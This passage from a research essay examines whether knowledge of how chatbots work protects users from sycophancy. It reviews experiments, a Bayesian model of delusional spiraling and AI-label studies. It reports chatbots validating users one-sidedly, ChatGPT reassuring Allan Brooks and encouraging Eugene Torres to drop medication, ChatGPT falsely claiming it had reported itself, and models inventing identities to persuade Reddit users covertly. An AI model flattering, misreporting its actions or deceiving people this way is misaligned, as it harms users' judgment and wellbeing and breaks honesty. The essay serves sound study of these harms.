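The absence of an interaction doesn't show that sycophancy had the same effect under both labels. The published interval for study 2b puts its effect on feeling in the right between about 1.2 and 1.9 points, a margin of about a third of a point either way. If that margin applies to each label separately, the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as wide, or nearly half a point. So even if the two measured effects had been identical, the AI label could have reduced the true effect by about 30%. For willingness to make amends, the same rough calculation gives more than 40%. Protection of that size would be similar to what warnings achieved in some of the older experiments on human persuaders. Study 2b therefore makes strong protection from an AI label unlikely, but it doesn't rule out moderate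 protection.

The bigger limitation is that the label reveals only the source, not a tactic, so Friestad and Wright's account wouldn't predict much protection from it. Researchers have also tested warnings about sycophancy itself, which do reveal a tactic.

The paper offers some evidence that people's view of the adviser matters. In study 2b, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. In study 2a, it had a stronger effect on how much people felt in the right if they had a positive attitude to AI. If a lesson on how developers train chatbots made people see chatbots as less objective, it might weaken the effect of their flattery. An AI label won't reliably do that, since many people think machines are more objective than humans. But the researchers didn't assign perceived objectivity at random, so perhaps people who already felt in the right were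 both easier to reassure and quicker to call a reassuring reply objective.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the effects held regardless of people's familiarity with AI. This is very weak evidence about understanding. In an earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025, "AI knowledge" meant the number of AI models a person had heard of. The researchers suggest that AI literacy programmes covering sycophancy could help, so they don't treat their results as evidence that teaching is futile.

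### Why knowledge might not help

One proposed reason is that feeling understood is pleasant whatever its source. If the café owner feels better about herself after the chatbot praises her, an explanation of reward models won't take the feeling away. The experiments on random praise and department stores fit this idea, but they mostly concern mood and liking.

In a more recent experiment, people enjoyed talking to a sycophantic chatbot mainly because it validated them, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. But their attitudes became more extreme and certain mainly because the chatbot presented facts one-sidedly. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

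This makes the first explanation less convincing for beliefs than for enjoyment, and it means knowledge could help with beliefs. A user can't easily decide not to enjoy a compliment, but she can ask what the reply left out, provided she notices the need. The models in Cheng and colleagues' study rarely told users outright that they were right, and usually wrote in neutral, academic language. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A user watching for gushing praise could miss this kind of approval.

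People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but believe that the flattery works on somebody else. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect, the tendency to think that a message influences others more than oneself. A user who believes this could understand sycophancy well and still see no need to guard against it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the Cheng study, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centered and dogmatic.

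That is plausible, and participants in the older computer experiments did deny their own social responses. But none of the experiments described here asked people to compare the effect on themselves with the effect on others, or tested whether those who felt immune were more affected. Stanford University also reports that participants called the sycophantic and critical chatbots objective equally often, and suggests that participants couldn't tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. The equal ratings don't establish this, since people might notice that a chatbot agrees with them and think it is objective because they are right.

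The last explanation is that understanding a model makes people rely on it more. Someone who knows how a chatbot works may feel able to catch its mistakes, and so check its answers less. The 2004 finding about experienced users and flattery is some evidence for this, and the 2007 finding about teams is some evidence against it, but both concern experience with computers rather than knowledge of how language models work. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to teach some people how a model works, then measure both how much they check its answers and how much it persuades them.

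### Do experts notice when AI influences them?

*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), an essay in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, applies the argument to scientists. It begins with a neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and doesn't worry about its influence, because her mind is active and she doesn't feel bound by the comments. Requarth thinks this is the wrong test. An expert can spot a bad suggestion, but noticing that her sense of the whole problem has shifted is a different skill. If a chatbot points out a weakness in her draft, she may reject its solution and still spend the afternoon on that weakness instead of a worse one.

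This adds to the case because it describes an influence that people wouldn't catch by knowing about flattery. People who judge by whether they feel influenced will probably miss some of it too. Requarth's evidence is more mixed.

He reports the results of *Silicon sycophants* accurately, but he doesn't mention that the experiment had only 41 participants, and he concludes from it that knowing about flattery doesn't protect people from it. He also omits Miura and Nittono's weaker results. He correctly reports Cheng and colleagues' findings that models affirmed users nearly 50% more often than people did and that participants often called sycophantic models objective or fair. But he leaves out that participants said this about critical models just as often, as well as study 2b, the part of the paper most relevant to his argument.

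Several of his other examples concern professional expertise. German legal professionals gave sentences that depended on a roll of loaded dice. A manipulated asking price swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', though the agents were more likely to deny it. These findings are good reasons to doubt that experts can report what influenced them. But knowing property prices is different from knowing how a language model produces an answer, and the agents were influenced by a price rather than an argument.

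Requarth addresses knowledge of AI directly, with a study in which people used ChatGPT on law school admission questions. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance and less accurate in judging it. He concludes that knowledge about AI "degraded" people's ability to monitor themselves. But confident people may be more likely to take an interest in AI or to rate their own literacy highly. The study also measured how well people judged their scores, not how far a chatbot could persuade them.

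Requarth is more careful towards the end. He allows that scientific training may make people more resistant than the general public, but bets that the resistance falls short of 100% and argues that anybody who claims to be an exception should have to prove it. That is reasonable for a claim of immunity. But his conclusion is much weaker than his title, and someone who believes that knowledge halves a chatbot's influence could accept it. He most wants to see a study that follows scientists who use AI in their own field and looks for shifts in their thinking that they hadn't noticed. He says nobody has run it. To show whether expertise helps, the study would also need to follow people without that expertise.

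## The case that even full knowledge leaves some risk: a model of the ideal reasoner

Requarth's argument, like the experiments on praise, depends on human weaknesses, but the third position holds that a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a user who understood its strategy and reasoned perfectly from everything it told her.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model of a conversation to argue that even full knowledge leaves some risk. They wanted to explain delusional spiraling, in which someone is very sure of something outlandish after long conversations with a chatbot. The study has no human participants. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who gives each possibility a probability and revises it by exactly the right amount after each piece of evidence, given what she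 believes about where the evidence came from. The results depend almost entirely on whether that belief is correct.

### How the model works

The user and the bot discuss a fact, H, that has only two possible values. Chandra and colleagues use the safety of vaccines as their example, but the café plan works just as well. Suppose the café would lose money, and its owner starts out thinking that profit and loss are equally likely. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

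1. She states an opinion, drawn at random from her current beliefs. If she is 60% sure that the café will make money, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts about the café, each either encouraging or discouraging. Because the plan is bad, each fact has a 3/5 chance of being discouraging and a 2/5 chance of being encouraging. For a good plan, the chances would be the other way round.
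3. The bot replies with one claim. With probability π, it gives the reply that will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

π is the bot's rate of sycophancy. A sycophantic reply supports whatever she says about the café, even that it will fail, so the bot has no aim of convincing her that the café is a good idea. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

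### One round by hand

Suppose the owner says the café will make money, and the bot replies that a similar one across town is always full. In this model, a naive user believes that the bot always picks its facts at random. An encouraging fact would then have a 3/5 chance of turning up if the plan is good and a 2/5 chance if it is bad, so seeing one multiplies her odds that the plan is good by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5, and raises her confidence from 50% to 60%.

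A discouraging reply would divide her odds by 1.5. To be 99% confident, she needs odds of 99 to 1. She reaches that level once encouraging replies outnumber discouraging ones by 12, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

An impartial bot gives her an encouraging reply only 40% of the time, so she will usually learn the truth. A sycophantic bot limited to true facts can encourage her whenever at least one of its two facts is encouraging, which happens 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, of the time. If the bot can invent facts, it can always encourage her.

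The spiral occurs because her confidence affects what she says next. At 60% confidence, she is more likely to state the optimistic opinion again, which makes another encouraging reply more likely. If the bot is limited to facts and always sycophantic, the chance of encouragement is 64% after an optimistic statement and 16% after a pessimistic one. Once she is about 71% confident, the next reply she gets is more likely to strengthen her mistaken belief than to weaken it.

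### Naive and informed users

Chandra and colleagues compared the naive user with an informed one, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates both π and the truth about the café as the conversation goes on. Each kind of user talked to a bot that could invent facts and to one that could only choose which facts to report.

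| User | Sycophantic bot | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Can invent facts | Above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1, rising to half of conversations at π = 1 |
| Naive | Can only select true facts | Fewer than with invention, but above the baseline from π = 0.1 and rising |
| Informed | Can invent facts | Far fewer than for the naive user; above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, declining from about 0.6 |
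| Informed | Can only select true facts | Fewer than for the naive user, but above the baseline from π = 0.2, and more than with invention |

A separate calculation under the same rules, for a conversation that can go on indefinitely, puts the naive user's chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood at about 0.8% with an impartial bot. The chance is about 30% with a bot that invents facts in half its replies, and 15% with one that is always sycophantic but never says anything false.

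Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that made random claims regardless of what the user had said. At every π above zero, it caused fewer spirals in naive users than the sycophantic bot that could invent facts, so false information alone doesn't explain the sycophantic bot's effect.

The informed user does better because she gives agreement less weight. In the first round with a bot that can invent facts, she says that the café will make money, and the bot encourages her. Averaging over the possible values of π, she would expect this reply 80% of the time if the plan were good and 70% if it were bad. Her odds therefore rise by a factor of only 8/7, and her confidence reaches 53%, compared with 60% for a naive user. If the bot had contradicted her, she would have known that the reply wasn't flattery, and her confidence would have dropped to 40%, just as a naive user's would.

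With the bot that can only select facts, the corresponding chances are 72% and 52%, and an encouraging reply raises her confidence to 58%. She is right to give it more weight, because it is true and the bot couldn't have given it if both facts had been discouraging. But several such replies in a row can therefore change her opinion a lot. Another reason this bot is more dangerous to her, Chandra and colleagues suspect, is that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them. When a bot invents facts very often, its replies match her opinions so regularly that she soon stops relying on them, so she learns little about the café but isn't deluded.

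This affects what a lesson about chatbots should cover. A user who has learned only that chatbots make things up might check every claim, find them all true, and still trust a completely one-sided selection of facts.

### Persuading a judge who knows the strategy

Someone can know exactly how a speaker chooses what to say and still be steered by those choices. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and Chandra and colleagues compare their result to it. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

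Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent, and with a perfect one she convicts the 300. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 300 guilty defendants and 300 of the 700 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get this result.

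The prosecutor can't change the judge's beliefs on average. Her estimate of guilt is 50% for the 600 people incriminated and zero for the other 400, which averages out at the 30% she started with. Bayes' rule requires this of anyone who understands how the evidence was produced. But the prosecutor can arrange the evidence so that her estimate just reaches the level at which she convicts in as many cases as possible.

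How much he gains therefore depends on how sure the judge must be before she convicts. If she had to be 99% sure, he could get only about three innocent defendants convicted along with the 300 guilty ones, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to just over 30%. The chatbot model also uses a 99% threshold for its spirals.

### How large the remaining risk can be

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the informed user's risk. Chandra and colleagues estimate that risk by simulation, but the calculation here is not in their paper.

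Take all the conversations in which the owner becomes 99% confident that her café will make money, and stop each one at the moment she gets there. Her odds are then at least 99 to 1. She started at even odds and understands how the bot works, so the conversation she has just had must be at least 99 times more probable if the plan is good than if it is bad. Adding up all these conversations gives

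P(she reaches 99% | the plan is bad) ≤ P(she reaches 99% | the plan is good) ÷ 99 ≤ 1/99

The last step holds because no probability can be more than 1. So if the plan is bad, she has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure that it is good, however long she talks to the bot. This limit applies to her average risk across the values of π she thought possible at the start, weighted by how likely she thought each was. Her risk could be higher at some values, but if she began by treating all values as equally likely, her average risk over the range from 0 to 0.5 can't be more than about 2%. If she knew π exactly, the 1% limit would apply at that value.

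Even an honest bot uses up part of this allowance, because honest evidence is sometimes misleading. The naive user assumes the bot is impartial. When she is right, her 0.8% risk comes only from evidence that misleads by chance.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a naive user of a sycophantic bot, because she is wrong about where the replies come from. Averaged over all values of π, her risk with a bot that invents facts is roughly one in four. Knowing the bot's strategy therefore prevents at least 95% of the catastrophic spirals in this model. The model strongly supports the first position and also supports the third, though only for a user who can turn her knowledge into correct probabilities.

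Press coverage has overstated the result. The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, presents a set of simulations as a proof and omits how rarely the informed user is misled. With 10,000 conversations at each setting, even a very small increase over the baseline can be statistically significant, and Chandra and colleagues describe some of the increases as small.

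They argue that small increases still matter because so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This is a reasonable point. If a million informed users each had a conversation like the one in the model, the ceiling would allow about 10,000 of them to become nearly certain of something false. But few conversations consist of 100 rounds about a single question on which the user starts out undecided. The ceiling is also much lower for claims that seem unlikely at first. It is about 0.1% for someone who starts out thinking a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and about 0.01% for someone who starts at 1%. An ideal informed user would almost never end up convinced that she was living in a simulation, so informed people who do are probably not reasoning as she would.

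### What the model leaves out

The model's informed user changes how she interprets replies but not what she types, whereas real users can change both. Dubois and colleagues found that language models are less sycophantic when people ask questions instead of stating opinions. Hiding her opinion would help even the naive user in this model. If she tossed a coin each round to decide which opinion to state, a sycophantic bot limited to true facts would encourage her 64% of the time after one opinion and 16% after the other. That averages 40%, the same rate as an impartial bot. Her chance of a spiral would fall from about 15% to 0.8%, even if she suspected nothing. This wouldn't work as well against a bot that invents facts, because she would hear falsehoods supporting both opinions.

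The ideal reasoner also can't ask an accountant, look up rents or close the chat window. Chandra and colleagues say that she sets an upper limit on how robust people could be against sycophantic chatbots, but that limit applies only to people who have no other source and keep talking to the same bot. An ordinary person who shows the plan to a friend who owns a café may be safer than she is.

In other ways the model's user is safer than real people, because she has no feelings about the bot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the messages that could be traced to a specific language model came from conversations with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance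 to the user or the conversation. All 19 people expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, in a sample of people selected because they reported harm, but it suggests that affection could keep people talking to a chatbot. The model leaves out this effect and assumes that conversations last 100 rounds.

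The ideal reasoner doesn't get tired either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others close to the user. Of the full set, 40.5% described a loss of insight and 15.7% a loss of sleep. Knowing how chatbots work may not help someone much if they are no longer able to apply that knowledge. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this kind of model to include a love of flattery and the reliability of the user's other sources, but it is still a model.

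Finally, the model assumes that π stays fixed however users behave. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show why this assumption might be wrong. In their economic model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as it advertises, and users can check the answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to make the chatbot sycophantic about at least some questions, even though agreement itself earns it nothing. So if people learn to be suspicious only when a chatbot surprises them, they could encourage the sycophancy they are worried about.

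π is also hard to estimate for real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50 to 70%, based on tests by Fanous and others on medical and mathematical questions. In those tests, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Newer models may also differ. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in SpiralBench, which uses simulated conversations, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had reported spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with spirals.

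### An experiment with unsuspecting users

People seem to be misled in roughly the way the model predicts for naive users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) begins with a similar mathematical argument. A user forms a hypothesis and asks a chatbot for evidence, and the chatbot generates examples as if the hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this and treats the examples as independent evidence. Each such user becomes surer of her first guess, but on average their beliefs get no closer to the truth.

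They then tested 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them a new sequence before the next round.

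One group's chatbot had instructions to confirm each guess, for example with 8-10-12. The second group's chatbot had instructions to give sequences that broke the guessed rule but fitted the true one, such as 2-8-14. The third group got even numbers from a random list, regardless of their guesses. The fourth group's chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to give, and the fifth group's had instructions to be warm and make people feel intelligent.

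Only 5.9% of people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random sequences. Yet the ordinary chatbot's users became 5.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while people whose guesses were always confirmed became 9.5 points more confident. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among people whose guesses the chatbot contradicted. It fell by 56.8 points among those given random sequences, most of whom never found the rule but came to doubt their wrong answers.

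The chatbot instructed to flatter did no worse than the ordinary one, with 11.8% of its users finding the rule. The harm seems to have come from which examples people saw, and little of it from the chatbot's warmth. This fits the model, in which a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false.

The evidence is weaker on some points. People whose guesses the chatbot confirmed found the rule less often (8.4%) than those whose guesses it contradicted (14.1%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences was exploratory, and 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses were confirmed. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the puzzle is abstract and the stakes are low. An ordinary chatbot might produce confirming examples because it interprets a stated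 guess as a request for illustrations, not because it is sycophantic.

Nobody in the experiment was told how the chatbot chose its sequences, so the results don't directly show whether knowing this would help. Researchers could easily add a group who were told. If the theory is right, that group should stop treating a matching sequence as confirmation, and their confidence should stay flat or fall. They wouldn't necessarily find the rule more often, because they would still have no better evidence.

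### Two men who became suspicious

Chandra and colleagues open their case against relying on awareness with two real people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots might be sycophantic.

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). In May 2025 he began discussing with it the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) reports that, with ChatGPT's encouragement, he gave up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends. When he grew suspicious, the chatbot told him, "I lied. I manipulated."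 It may again have been agreeing with what he believed, since he now thought it was manipulating him.

How much the chatbot contributed to Torres's delusions is uncertain. Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objected that the New York Times story about him showed ChatGPT feeding the delusions but offered no evidence that it had caused them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) makes the same point about such cases generally, since the available evidence couldn't yet rule out that people's delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said.

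The record is fuller for Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on his entire conversation history. Over 21 days and about 300 hours in May 2025, he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments and power a levitation machine. He had not finished high school and doubted the idea from the first night, when he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

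These cases are weaker evidence for the third position than they seem. Neither man started with the knowledge that the informed user in the model has. The Times reported that both were unaware of sycophancy at first and had already heard a great deal of flattery by the time they suspected it. An ideal reasoner who learned about sycophancy late would discount everything she had heard. Someone who discounted only the later replies would still be influenced by the earlier ones. If she was already 90% convinced of a falsehood, her maximum chance of becoming 99% convinced would be about 9% instead of 1%.

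Brooks also took his doubts about ChatGPT to ChatGPT itself. If it would have reassured him whether or not the formula worked, 50 reassurances were no better evidence than one. He finally got help from outside the conversation when he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. But when the Times put a version of Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 into the middle of his ChatGPT conversation, both continued to confirm his breakthroughs. Starting a new conversation seems to have mattered more than the choice of chatbot, and someone who knew that language models build on the conversation so far would have had a reason to start one sooner.

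Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, is closer to the informed user. He later analyzed Brooks's transcript, in which ChatGPT repeatedly insisted that it had reported its own behavior to the company. Adler knew that it had no way to do this. But he told Fortune China (2025) that it was so convincing and persistent that he began to wonder whether it had gained the ability and he was wrong. He settled the question by contacting OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT had not gained this ability.

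## Does it matter whether people know the speaker is a machine?

Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks always knew that they were talking to a program, and both still believed what it told them. But their cases can't show whether they would have been even easier to convince if they had thought it was a person. Researchers test this by showing people the same words with different labels for the source. That method makes knowing the source the easiest kind of knowledge to test, and it is also the kind lawmakers have chosen to require.

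Cheng and colleagues found that an AI label lowered people's opinion of an adviser without significantly changing the effect of its flattery. Most experiments that used arguments instead of flattery have also found that labels make little difference to persuasion. The exceptions suggest when a label might matter.

### Labels on written arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each person read a message about one of four policies: geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or the legal liability of social media platforms. The researchers picked topics that people rarely argue about, since firm opinions are harder to shift. AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

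One group read that the message came from an "expert AI model" trained in US policy. A second group read that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and a third saw no author. 92% of the people given a label believed it.

The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, and 1.04 points less than people who thought a human expert had written the message. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

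This result doesn't rule out some protection. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label compared with no label runs from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more, so the label could have reduced the overall 9.74-point persuasive effect by up to about 18%. Compared with the human label, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by up to 2.89 points, or about 30%. That limit rose to about 38% when Gallegos and colleagues excluded the 86 people who hadn't believed their label.

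The 18% limit applies to the effect of the label, and the limit for the effect of knowing that AI wrote the message is higher. Even without a label, 31% of readers thought AI had written the message, compared with 95% of those who saw the AI label, so the label changed the beliefs of roughly 64% of readers. If the label works only by changing that belief, it could have reduced persuasion among those readers by up to 28%. The study also had no group that read an unrelated message, so some of the 9.74 points may have come from answering the same question twice. If so, the 18% and 28% limits should both be somewhat higher.

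The word "expert" may also have cancelled out some distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues used it because developers describe their models this way. They tested whether the labels' effects varied with people's party, education, age, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI, and only age made a significant difference. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points (interval 0.5 to 5.8).

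A plainer label on a newer chatbot did no better at protecting people from persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a July 2026 experiment in which British adults talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 among people who saw no label. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

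But this experiment shows little about the effect of knowing that the speaker is a machine, because nearly everyone already knew. Between 98 and 99% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The result shows that a label is of little use when people have already worked out that they are talking to an AI.

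### Chatbots passed off as people

To test whether knowing that the speaker is a machine matters in a conversation, researchers have to convince some participants that a chatbot is human. They have mostly done this with chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. In a 2024 experiment described in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people who knew they were talking to a model became about 16.5 points less sure of a conspiracy theory they believed, compared with people who had an unrelated conversation. Knowing that the speaker was a machine may have helped. Someone who believes the moon landing was staged might find it easier to back down in front of a program than a person, and might not suspect a program of having a political motive.

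Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people and GPT-4o. Participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and the model argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", and varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

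The deception worked on many participants, but not all. In the expert group, 45% wrote comments that clearly treated the partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. People who suspected an AI didn't change their beliefs significantly more or less than people who thought they were talking to a human.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It was about 518,000 to 1 in favor of the model without the label or the tone. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the simpler model leaves out six possible effects at once, and a factor of about 9 for each would multiply to the same total. The margin of error for the label would be around 2.4 points, judging by the comparison between the two kinds of belief, which split the sample about as evenly. The average effect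 was about 7.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a reduction of around 30%.

A similar experiment with a newer model did find a difference. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) had a final sample of 554 Americans and Britons with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with each person against a COVID conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group instead chatted with the model about the fire department. The researchers told some people that their partner was an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human story believable, they delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

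The AI label made the chatbot less persuasive, although Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite. Compared with the control group, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human. That is protection of about 43% (1 − 7.9/13.8). The interval for the gap between the labels was wide, from 2.6 to 9.2 points, which corresponds to protection of roughly 19 to 67%.

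The gap is probably inflated because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who would otherwise have been in the human group. The researchers acknowledge that this may have left the most gullible participants. Equally suspicious people in the AI group stayed in, because they had nothing to doubt. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, putting them back would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, it would shrink to about 1.7.

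If some of the gap is real, the label seems to have made people less willing to see their partner as fair. They rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as a greater threat to their freedom and self-image. A statistical analysis linked the difference in perceived neutrality to the difference in belief change. However, people gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may have rated their partner more favorably because of it.

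Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. People may be warier of AI when the subject is their health, and they may have become warier in general since Boissin and colleagues ran their study. Both are plausible, but neither study tested them. Here, the people whom the label protected from persuasion held on more firmly to a false belief about COVID that a chatbot was trying to correct.

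### Health campaigns and emotional support

Studies of health campaigns often find that people think less of messages labelled as AI-written, but rarely show that the label makes the messages less persuasive. Chang, Cai and Zhao's *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) describes an early experiment by Karinshak and others that used vaccination messages written by GPT-3, a 2020 model. When people didn't know who had written the messages, they rated GPT-3's above real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When they knew, they preferred the agency's messages and trusted the AI's less.

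Chang and colleagues tested anti-smoking messages written by ChatGPT 3.5 on 480 American smokers. They told some smokers that the campaign came from AI and others that it came from experts and creative writers. The smokers found the AI less credible as a source, but the label changed nothing else the researchers measured. This is weak evidence that labels don't reduce persuasion, because the messages hadn't significantly increased smokers' intention to quit. The messages did make smokers more worried about the health effects described, and the AI label didn't significantly weaken that effect.

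In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) found no overall penalty for labelling advertisements as AI-made. They showed 614 young Australians 50 advertisements against vaping, half of them made with Claude 3 and the image generator Midjourney. The advertisements carried no label, an AI label, a World Health Organization label, or a label naming both. On a 7-point scale, people rated the AI-made advertisements 4.77 for convincingness with the AI label and 4.91 with no label, a difference well within the margin of error. But participants only rated how effective the advertisements seemed, and nobody measured whether their attitudes to vaping had changed.

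Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably predict which messages persuade them. Studies that measure only ratings can therefore find that AI labels lower them even when the labels don't make people harder to persuade. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reported that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which Chang and colleagues summarise, covered 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behavior, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

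The label matters more when people want something from the speaker besides information. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had participants describe a situation in their lives and compared how they responded to replies from an AI and from people. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

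This makes sense, because feeling heard depends partly on believing somebody has listened. A statistic about vaccines is equally true whoever quotes it, but "I understand how hard that must have been" means less when nobody is there to understand. Flattery falls in between. The woman with the café plan might enjoy the chatbot's praise less because it came from a program, but still take it as a sign that her plan is good. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this pattern.

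### Covert persuasion on Reddit

Outside the laboratory, people may not be told that a persuader is an AI, and they don't reliably notice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes an experiment in which people debated a partner without knowing whether it was a person or a language model. They recognised the models about 75% of the time, but recognised humans no more often than chance.

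The best-known field test took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, so there is a public record of which comments persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there without telling the users or moderators.

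The models invented identities for some of the comments. One account claimed to be a rape victim, another to be a trauma counsellor, and another to be a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed each poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts, so that the comments could appeal to them personally.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. They also wrote that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was behind the comments.

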